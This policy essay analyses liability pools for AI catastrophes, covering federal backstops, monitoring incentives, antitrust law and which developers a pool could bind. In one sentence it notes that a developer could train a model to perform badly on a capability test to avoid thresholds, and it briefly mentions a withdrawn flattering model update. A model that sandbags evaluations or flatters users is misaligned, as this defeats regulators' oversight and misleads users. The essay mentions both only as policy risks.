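Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds mainly because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares, so investors would lose money on their bonds and shares at once and would want a higher return. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. The article argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't trust the test for a payout.

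### A government layer above the pool

In September 2026, in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Allen proposed that Congress prepare a federal layer of coverage for AI catastrophes that private insurers and the industry can't absorb. Private insurance would pay first, up to roughly $500 million, followed by an industry-funded pool, up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and then the government. Allen takes these amounts from the insurance blueprint by Trout and colleagues but considers the order more important, because developers and insurers keep a stake in preventing losses only if their money is used first.

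The federal terrorism insurance programme is another possible model, but Allen rejects it, arguing that it works as a subsidy and may have encouraged risk-taking. Allen prefers the Price-Anderson Act as a template but describes its federal layer as more certain than it is, since Congress would decide whether to pay only after an accident. An AI law would have to include a definite promise to pay for lenders and victims to rely on it.

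The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, including the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it. Allen points to the dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024.

Allen would prepare the federal layer in stages, after the government had built a database of AI incidents and identified which losses insurers exclude, because Congress would otherwise lack the information to set the amounts. But a database of everyday incidents would provide little information about catastrophes. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a way to start sooner. The federal government has for years required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist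 attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. The results would be guesses, but they would show how much insurers already expected to pay and where their coverage ended.

A government layer that never pays out would cost the budget nothing, as Allen notes, but the promise to pay could change behaviour. Lenders would worry less about a developer if taxpayers covered its worst losses. Trout and colleagues answer that the government is already the insurer of last resort, because it can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it commits in advance, it can at least charge premiums and require security measures and disclosure. They add that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income. But there was no catastrophe in that period, so the income is weak evidence that the fees would cover one.

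### What a limit does to monitoring

Most of these remedies keep the members solvent by reducing or delaying what they owe, which also reduces what they gain by checking one another. Suppose again that an inspection cuts the yearly chance of a disaster caused by Birch by 0.1 percentage points. Without a limit, the inspection saves each peer an expected $16 million a year. If Birch still pays the first $20 billion, but the pool pays only the next $20 billion and the government pays the remaining $60 billion, each peer owes $4 billion and the same inspection saves it only $4 million a year.

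The table also includes two ways of collecting more money over time. In one, the peers pay the full $16 billion at $2 billion a year. In the other, the government pays its $60 billion and then recovers it from the five peers over 20 years. Later payments count for less, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

| Arrangement | Present cost of the disaster to each peer | Yearly value of the inspection to each | Yearly value to all five |
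|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion at once | $16 billion | $16 million | $80 million |
| $2 billion a year for eight years | $10.7 billion | $10.7 million | $53 million |
| $4 billion, with government paying the rest | $4 billion | $4 million | $20 million |
| $4 billion, then $600 million a year for 20 years | $9.1 billion | $9.1 million | $46 million |

If the inspection costs $20 million, the five peers would only break even under the fixed limit, and they would lose money on it if they expected to win any customers from Birch. Recovering the government's money over 20 years would keep more than half of the original incentive, and a solvent developer could probably afford the yearly payments. But the industry would still be paying for Birch's mistake long after some of the peers had stopped training frontier models, so legislators would need to specify whether a departing member still owed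 its share.

The first row overstates the effect of an unlimited call, because other members may also be unable to pay their share. A developer with $5 billion has no more reason to monitor Birch if its share is $16 billion than if it is $5 billion. A limit set just above that developer's means would therefore barely reduce its monitoring, but the same limit would remove most of Alphabet's incentive to monitor. Limits that rise with a member's resources would preserve more of the incentive than a single limit, although the richest members would then pay most of the bill and would want most of the say over who inspects whom.

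## Whether pools and joint safety bodies would break competition law

Developers that inspect and rate one another and can refuse one another insurance could use these powers to hold a competitor back. US competition (antitrust) law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers or rivals who lose money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times what they lost. Members of a liability pool would risk such lawsuits even if their only aim was to prevent disasters.

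### How a pool could harm competition

To price Birch's risk, a mutual would ask what Birch was training, on how many chips, and when it planned to release the result. Suppose Alder's managers learned from the mutual that Birch's next model was four months late. Alder could then put off a price cut it would otherwise have made, without any agreement with Birch. The Justice Department recently settled a case of this general kind against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the allegation was that producers used the company's reports to raise prices and reduce output.

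Members might also agree to delay their releases. A three-month delay for more testing would probably make everyone's models safer. It would also spare each developer three months of competition from rivals' new models, while customers kept paying for older ones.

Common safety standards can shut out small companies. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion a year and 20 percent at one earning $100 million.

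The developers who own a mutual could harm a competitor most by refusing to insure it. If the law made catastrophe insurance compulsory and the mutual were the only seller, that competitor could not release a model.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

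Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification may not help the companies. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competitive bidding would produce bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not argue that competition was itself the danger. Friedman, Thomas and Amodei all make nearly the same argument as the engineers when they say that competition makes AI developers careless.

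A pool would do better to argue that its standards help competition. Customers who cannot judge a model's security might buy more readily if they could rely on a common test, much as they rely on a safety mark on a lamp. That argument works for a test whose results customers can see, but it is much weaker for an agreement to release nothing until spring.

Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal promise to stop carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a common auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, fall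 in between. Felstead points out that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

A mutual would resemble the common auditor. If it told Birch to delay a model because Birch's safeguards had failed a test, it would be setting terms for the risk it was insuring. Telling Alder to delay because Birch had failed seems much harder to defend, although it might prevent more harm if the two models shared a flaw.

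### Expulsion, and standards written by rivals

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas who did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange, depended on private telephone wires to firms that did. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and refused to explain why. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the Supreme Court held that the disconnection was an illegal boycott. Congress had given the Exchange power to regulate its members, but that did not excuse it for cutting off a competitor without notice or a hearing, especially since the SEC had no power to review the decision.

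The Court later narrowed that ruling. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply shop without a hearing, and the Court said that this was not automatically illegal. Judges should condemn an expulsion outright only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. A mutual that sold the only cover a developer could legally use would meet that test, so it would need written criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone the members did not employ.

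Government supervision can remove much of the risk. When investors challenged the Exchange's fixed commissions, the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that antitrust law did not apply, because the SEC had the power to review those rates and had used it. This gives Thomas a second reason, besides the constitutional one, to put his SRO under an agency. State backing without supervision does not give the same protection. In 2015 the Court refused immunity to North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, after it had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. If a state certified AI developers through a board of AI developers and did not supervise it, the board could expect to be refused immunity too.

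Informal encouragement from officials gives no immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and held that the knowledge and tacit approval of federal employees would not have given them immunity. The White House's instruction to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves would probably help them with a sympathetic prosecutor, but it does not bind a court.

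Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) shows how members can capture a body that writes standards. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, which threatened the makers of steel tubing. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a maker of plastic tubing $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Companies with a commercial interest in a private body's standards do not have the same freedom to pack its vote as they have to lobby a legislature.

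Steel companies needed 230 recruits to win a vote by a margin of four. In a safety body with six members, four developers that trained their models in the same way could outvote a fifth that had found a cheaper method, without recruiting anyone.

### What the insurance exemption covers

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where the states regulate it, unless insurers resort to boycott, coercion or intimidation. The exemption lets competing insurers pool their loss data and share risks that none would take alone. It protects arrangements such as American Nuclear Insurers, in which rival companies sell one policy together.

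The Supreme Court defined a boycott narrowly in Hartford Fire Insurance v. California (1993). Nineteen states had accused American insurers and London reinsurers of agreeing to cut back the standard liability policy for businesses, partly by removing pollution coverage. The Court held that insurers who jointly refuse to sell except on certain terms are not engaged in a boycott. Their refusal becomes a boycott when they also withhold unrelated business to force customers or competitors to accept those terms. Some of the states' allegations described this kind of pressure, so the lawsuit could continue.

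A mutual that refused to insure Damson until it tightened its security would probably keep its exemption, because the refusal concerns the risk it was being asked to insure. It would probably lose the exemption if it also persuaded property insurers to stop covering Damson's data centres.

Peer inspection is less likely to qualify for the insurance exemption. In Union Labor Life v. Pireno (1982), an insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court ruled that the committee's work was not the business of insurance, because it did not spread risk and involved people from outside the insurance industry. Engineers on loan from Alder who judged Birch's safeguards for a mutual would be in much the same position. Without the exemption, their inspection would be subject to ordinary antitrust law, but it would not automatically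 be illegal.

The exemption does not cover self-regulatory bodies that sell no insurance, or members who use a mutual's meetings to discuss release dates or prices for their models.

### The shipowners' clubs before the European Commission

No AI pool has been tested in court, but the shipowners' clubs have faced similar scrutiny. Since the 1980s the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, has repeatedly examined their agreements on sharing claims and competing for members.

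One of those agreements limits how far a club can undercut another to win a shipowner. Without such a limit, a club could attract an owner by charging too little to cover the likely claims, and leave the other clubs to pay part of the largest ones. In 1985 the Commission accepted the agreement for ten years.

When the clubs sought a renewal, the Commission objected that they all offered the same amount of cover, about $18 billion, although many owners would have preferred less. It also objected that the limits on undercutting applied to administrative costs, which are unrelated to claims. The clubs reduced the maximum cover to about $4.25 billion and allowed competition on administrative costs. In 1999 the Commission approved the arrangements for another ten years.

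The Commission found that sharing claims did not in itself restrict competition, because no club could have offered such cover alone. When companies jointly sell something that none could sell separately, customers do not lose any choice. The Commission opened another investigation in 2010, partly to see whether the clubs' rules kept other insurers out of the market, and closed it in 2012 without finding a breach.

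An AI pool could use the same reasoning to justify catastrophe cover. If Trout is right that ordinary insurers would not sell $2 billion of it per developer, a mutual that did would add a product to the market. A rule that members must also buy their everyday cover from the mutual would be harder to justify, since ordinary insurers already sell some of it. The Commission's objection to a single level of cover also suggests that the pool should let smaller developers buy less.

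The precedent is limited because the Commission was protecting shipowners from clubs that might stop competing with one another. Thousands of shipowners belong to the clubs, and none could easily use a club to hold back a rival. A mutual with six members would have no other club to compete with, and those members would be one another's main competitors.

### Protection that already exists

Developers can get some antitrust protection without new law. Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, argued in September 2026 that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He thinks the existing avenues differ in how much protection and oversight they provide.

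The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives bodies that write standards some protection. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the two federal antitrust agencies owes only actual damages if it loses. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved, and provide due process and appeals. SAFA would have trouble meeting those conditions if its three founders kept the decisions to themselves. The Act also covers audits against a qualifying body's standards, but it protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part, so the steel makers in Allied Tube would have been just as liable under it.

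Companies doing joint research can notify the agencies under a related statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and get the same limit on damages. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this rarely helps AI developers, because the statute suits formal contracts, and researchers who discover a flaw need to call a counterpart the same day. Its co-authors helped to shape a bill that would create a new exemption, so they have an interest in showing that existing protections are inadequate. They seem right about quick warnings, but a liability pool would be a formal contract, and its members could notify the agencies of any joint safety research.

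Companies can also ask for an opinion in advance. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions. In 2014 the Justice Department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which businesses would share information about cyberattacks. Such letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent flaw but acceptable for a pool that would take a year to set up. The letters do not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

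The two agencies appear to have no general guidance in force on collaboration between competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines, which dated from 2000. According to American Action Forum, they said the guidelines relied on "outdated analytical methods" and ignored technologies such as AI. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

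Several of the replies would do little for frontier developers. ICLE, a law and economics centre, wants safe harbours for collaborations whose members hold no more than 20 percent of the market, or 25 percent for joint research. The leading developers hold far more than that, so any useful pool would exceed both limits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, also wants protection to depend on market power. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that uncertainty hurts start-ups most, because they cannot pay lawyers to review each project. The Competitive Enterprise Institute instead asks for safe harbours specifically for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

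### The dispute over a waiver

Lawyers' caution already affects what developers discuss. Just Security reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have talked only guardedly about how to identify foreign companies that copy their models, and have not discussed how to stop them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial joint testing. The companies also have competitive reasons to stay silent, so it is hard to tell how much of the silence comes from the law.

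On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The risks it covers include help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system. Companies could share information and assistance, including staff on loan, to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay training or release, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

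A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop the conduct if it would probably increase the risks overall. But the bill does not require the department's approval or a waiting period after the notice, and the notice would stay secret. Its express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the clause on sharing information, so the main safeguard for delays is the required proof of safety purpose. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters.

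Cybersecurity is the model for this approach. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress enacted an exemption.

The dispute became public in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He said some of this would need government support and called for a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied two days later that his company would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company saw no need for a waiver and compared the talks to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic,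 Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. Their complaint, Buist v. Anthropic, alleges an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. It contains no leaked documents and relies on the executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are false, and after the engineers' case they may not need to. They do have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. The alleged harm falls on paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

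Officials were unsympathetic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had already warned AI companies about sharing information in April, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By early October, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

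Critics outside the government agreed with the administration on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, since the largest developers would gain from a slower race whether or not it made anyone safer. It applies less to the Schiff-Banks bill than to a broad waiver, because the bill would make companies prove their purpose.

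In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published anonymous answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organisation could do the safety work under existing law. A third objected that judges and agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh competition against safety.

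Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill. No exemption appears to have become law by early December. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists the Schiff-Banks bill only as introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

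Legislators could also make a waiver unnecessary. Felstead argues that if a statute ordered developers to stop at a certain level of capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation with speed limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

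### Which functions need an exemption

| What a pool might do | Main legal danger | Does it need an exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of attacks and near misses | Members learn one another's plans or prices | Probably not |
| Send independent inspectors | Inspectors pass on secrets | Probably not |
| Set minimum safety standards | Members use the standard against a rival | Probably not, if the process is open |
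| Pay victims jointly | Members stop buying cover that they could get separately | Probably not for catastrophes |
| Refuse cover that the law requires | Boycott of a competitor | Not if criteria are fair and an outsider hears appeals |
| Delay releases together | Agreement to limit output | Yes, or a government order |

Incident reports are the easiest case. Birch can describe how an attacker got past its safeguards without revealing when its next model is due. A statute would still help, because a researcher could then send the warning without waiting for a lawyer to review it. An article in Lawfare suggests that guidance might be enough for that, if the agencies promised to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

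The competition-law risk of inspections depends on who carries them out. Staff who work only for the mutual could see every member's training plans and report only a grade and a list of faults. Engineers on loan from competitors are riskier, so INPO's method would need changes, such as a long gap before an inspector returned to similar work.

Joint payment carries the least antitrust risk when a statute requires it. Under Friedman's rule, Alder would owe its share of the damages from Birch's blackout even if it had agreed to nothing. Friedman expects developers to then make agreements on safety practices and audits, and these might need the antitrust exemption he proposes. A right to make Birch delay a model would need the exemption most.

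Even with an exemption, refusing cover could keep a careful newcomer off the market as well as a reckless developer. States faced a similar problem with car insurance and set up plans that find cover for drivers whom ordinary insurers reject, usually at a high price. The joint underwriting association that Trout would use as a threat could do the same for AI developers. Damson could then buy cover from the association if its rivals shut it out, but so could a developer that had failed every inspection, as long as it could afford the premium.

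## Which developers a mandatory pool could bind

A law that required developers to hold catastrophe cover would have to specify which ones it applied to. This is easy for nuclear reactors, because nobody may run one in the United States without an NRC licence, each licence has a known operator, and the plant doesn't move. If a company sells the plant, the buyer takes over its place in the pool. AI developers need no such licence. They can train a model in one country and sell it in another, and once they publish its weights, anyone can copy, change and run it.

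### What the existing laws count

Several governments have already defined the most powerful developers, and a pool could borrow their definitions. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Its developer has the full set of duties if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) gives the same test. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test and uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic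 risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Neither threshold is high by current standards. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would pass the European threshold in just over a day and the American one in less than 12 days.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced this test with California's. Under the original test, a model could have met the first condition but not the second, because 10²⁶ operations would cost about $56 million at the chip speed above and a rental price of $2 an hour. Spending on AI research and development, which Thomas suggests as a possible measure, may be even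 harder to use, because a company like Google would have to separate it from its other research spending.

A fourth option is to test what models can do. OpenAI prefers this for some purposes, and its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed regular outside assessments for developers above set capability thresholds. The EU also has a version of this approach, since the Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other criteria even if its training compute was below the threshold (European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure).

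By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. These two criteria are also useful for comparing the rules here. Revenue does well on both, at least for listed companies. Developers can plan their training compute in advance, but usually only they and their cloud provider know the figure. Outsiders can test a released model's capability, but nobody knows the score before training. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, or keep its best model for internal use.

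### Who falls in and out

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the compute columns below are estimates.

| Developer | Revenue over $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Meta, SpaceX | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
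| Mistral | Probably not in 2025 | Unclear | Probably |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek | Probably not in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

A pool that used the California and New York test would therefore have five to eight members from this list, all American. The revenue condition would probably leave out the French company Mistral and the two Chinese companies, however much compute they used. The European test would add Mistral and perhaps the Chinese developers.

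Revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay than of the danger it poses. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train the most capable model in the world without meeting California's revenue test. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passed $500 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

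Parameter count, which Friedman suggests using in his formula, would be a poor substitute for compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training text. By this rule, training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations if the model uses every parameter for each fragment, which is above California's threshold. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each fragment. If this one used 40 billion, training would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European threshold.

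A capability rule would sort the developers differently. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent. A threshold of 80 percent on that test would exclude Ergo. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so a threshold on either test low enough to bind Amazon would also bind Moonshot.

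### Models that leave their maker's control

Amazon and Mistral publish the weights of some of their models. Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. Anyone with a copy of Amazon's Ergo can keep using it without the company's permission, so if someone discovers a dangerous flaw, Amazon can't withdraw the model the way OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering GPT-4o update.

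When a member publishes a model's weights, nearly all of the pool's useful monitoring has to happen in the weeks before release. Afterwards the other members can't press the developer to fix anything, but they may owe money for harm done by the copies for as long as people use them. A mutual could charge a single large premium at publication to cover later years as well. A pool that paid only after a disaster would probably need to give its members some say over the release itself, which raises the same competition problems as a joint delay.

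It may also be hard to hold the developer liable. Suppose a criminal strips the safeguards from a copy of an open model and uses it to attack a hospital. A court might decide that the criminal's changes caused the harm. Under Friedman's rule the other developers would then owe nothing, and the criminal probably couldn't pay.

The laws cover few of the people who modify models. California counts both the original training and later fine-tuning toward its 10²⁶ threshold, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise states that not every modification creates a new model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggested that a company becomes responsible for a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Removing a model's safeguards can take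 a tiny fraction of that. People who remove safeguards, the most dangerous kind of modification, would therefore stay outside a pool that used either test, and most of them would have too little money to be worth enrolling.

### Developers that split themselves up

Both state laws add up the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid the $500 million revenue threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But counting a parent's revenue doesn't make the parent pay. Suppose Birch puts its model business into a subsidiary with $1 billion and keeps the other $19 billion in the parent company. After the $100 billion blackout, the subsidiary pays its $1 billion and goes bankrupt. The exhaustion threshold is met, and Birch's rivals owe $99 billion instead of $80 billion. To prevent this, a pool would have to make each parent guarantee its subsidiary's debts, or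 count the whole group's money before requiring other developers to pay.

Investors who own a large minority stake are harder to classify. A company with 40 percent of a developer's shares may have considerable influence over it without legally controlling it. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own half or more, so Anthropic now has less to disclose than OpenAI.

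New York's law also comes closest to providing a membership list for a pool. From January, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The state will publish the names of developers that file. It opened registration in November, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reported.

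The penalties would be far too weak to enforce membership in a pool. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the costs it should have paid. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones. A pool might have six equal members, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that leaves $80 billion unpaid. Each member would owe $16 billion whenever one of the other five caused a disaster, an expected cost of $80 million a year. A developer that cared only about money would pay the penalties and stay out.

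### Three groups with different members

The existing industry groups offer another starting point, because their members have already agreed to work together on safety.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning SAFA | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
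| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

Only three of the eight companies belong to all three groups. A pool based on the Forum would leave out SpaceX, and one based on the Accord would leave out Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia signed the Accord but mainly sells chips, so its place in a developers' pool would depend on the models it trains itself. None of these companies is based in Europe or China, so a pool of all eight would still have no authority over Mistral, Moonshot or DeepSeek.

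The three SAFA planners would be the easiest to bring together, but they would make the smallest pool. If OpenAI caused Birch's $100 billion blackout and could pay only $20 billion, Google and Anthropic would owe $40 billion each. If Google or Anthropic caused it and left the same $80 billion unpaid, OpenAI would owe $40 billion, about a year of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Three members or thirty

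With more members, each owes less but has less reason to check the others. The table uses the same $80 billion shortfall, divided equally, and an inspection that cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. For a correlation of 0.3, the last column gives the pool's effective size, meaning the number of uncorrelated members that would spread risk equally well.

| Members | Each of the others owes | Yearly value of the inspection to each | Effective size |
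|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $40 billion | $40 million | 1.9 |
| 6 | $16 billion | $16 million | 2.4 |
| 12 | $7.3 billion | $7.3 million | 2.8 |
| 30 | $2.8 billion | $2.8 million | 3.1 |

If the inspection costs $20 million, a member would gain by paying for it alone in a pool of up to four, break even in a pool of five, and lose money in a pool of six or more unless others shared the cost. Growing a pool from three members to thirty divides each bill by more than 14 but raises the effective size only from 1.9 to 3.1. If the correlation were 0.01, the same growth would raise the effective size from 2.9 to 23, making a large pool much more attractive.

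The equal shares are unrealistic for thirty members, because there aren't thirty developers of similar size. Suppose six large developers each have $50 billion of AI revenue, another 24 small ones each have $500 million, and members pay in proportion to revenue. If one of the large developers leaves $80 billion unpaid, the 24 small ones together pay $3.7 billion, and each of the other five large ones owes $15.3 billion, compared with $16 billion if the small ones weren't members.

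The small members could still cause a large disaster. If one of them caused the $100 billion blackout and had only $1 billion, each large developer would owe about $15.9 billion for the failure of a company a hundredth of its size. Large developers would so gain little money from enrolling small ones and would take on 24 more risks. They might lobby for a high membership threshold for that reason and to avoid the expense of inspecting everybody.

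For the public, those extra risks are a reason to enrol the small developers. If they stayed outside the pool, nobody with money would have a stake in how they worked, and anyone they harmed could claim only the $1 billion. The law could keep the cost manageable by enrolling small developers only when their models passed a capability test, and by charging them for inspections according to their revenue.

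### What outsiders gain by staying out

A developer outside the pool owes nothing when a member fails. It can use any safety tools that members publish, and it benefits if the pool prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against the whole industry. When an outside developer fails, members may suffer the backlash without having had any right to inspect that developer.

The payments wouldn't give outsiders much of an advantage. In the six-member example, a member's expected payments of $80 million a year plus $20 million for inspections come to 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Delays matter more. If inspectors held up a member's model for a month at a cost of $300 million in profit, as in Birch's earlier choice, the delay would cost three times as much as a year's membership, and customers could meanwhile buy from an outsider that hadn't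 waited.

### Reaching developers abroad

Shipowners buy insurance partly because ports can turn away ships without it. An equivalent rule for AI would let only pool members sell in a country. The EU already has similar legal powers, although they don't cover a pool. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, wherever the provider is based. Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the European market.

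Non-European providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, unless their models are open-source and pose no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the authorities. A pool would also need a way to collect money from foreign developers. It could require them to deposit money or provide a letter of credit from a local bank before they sold anything.

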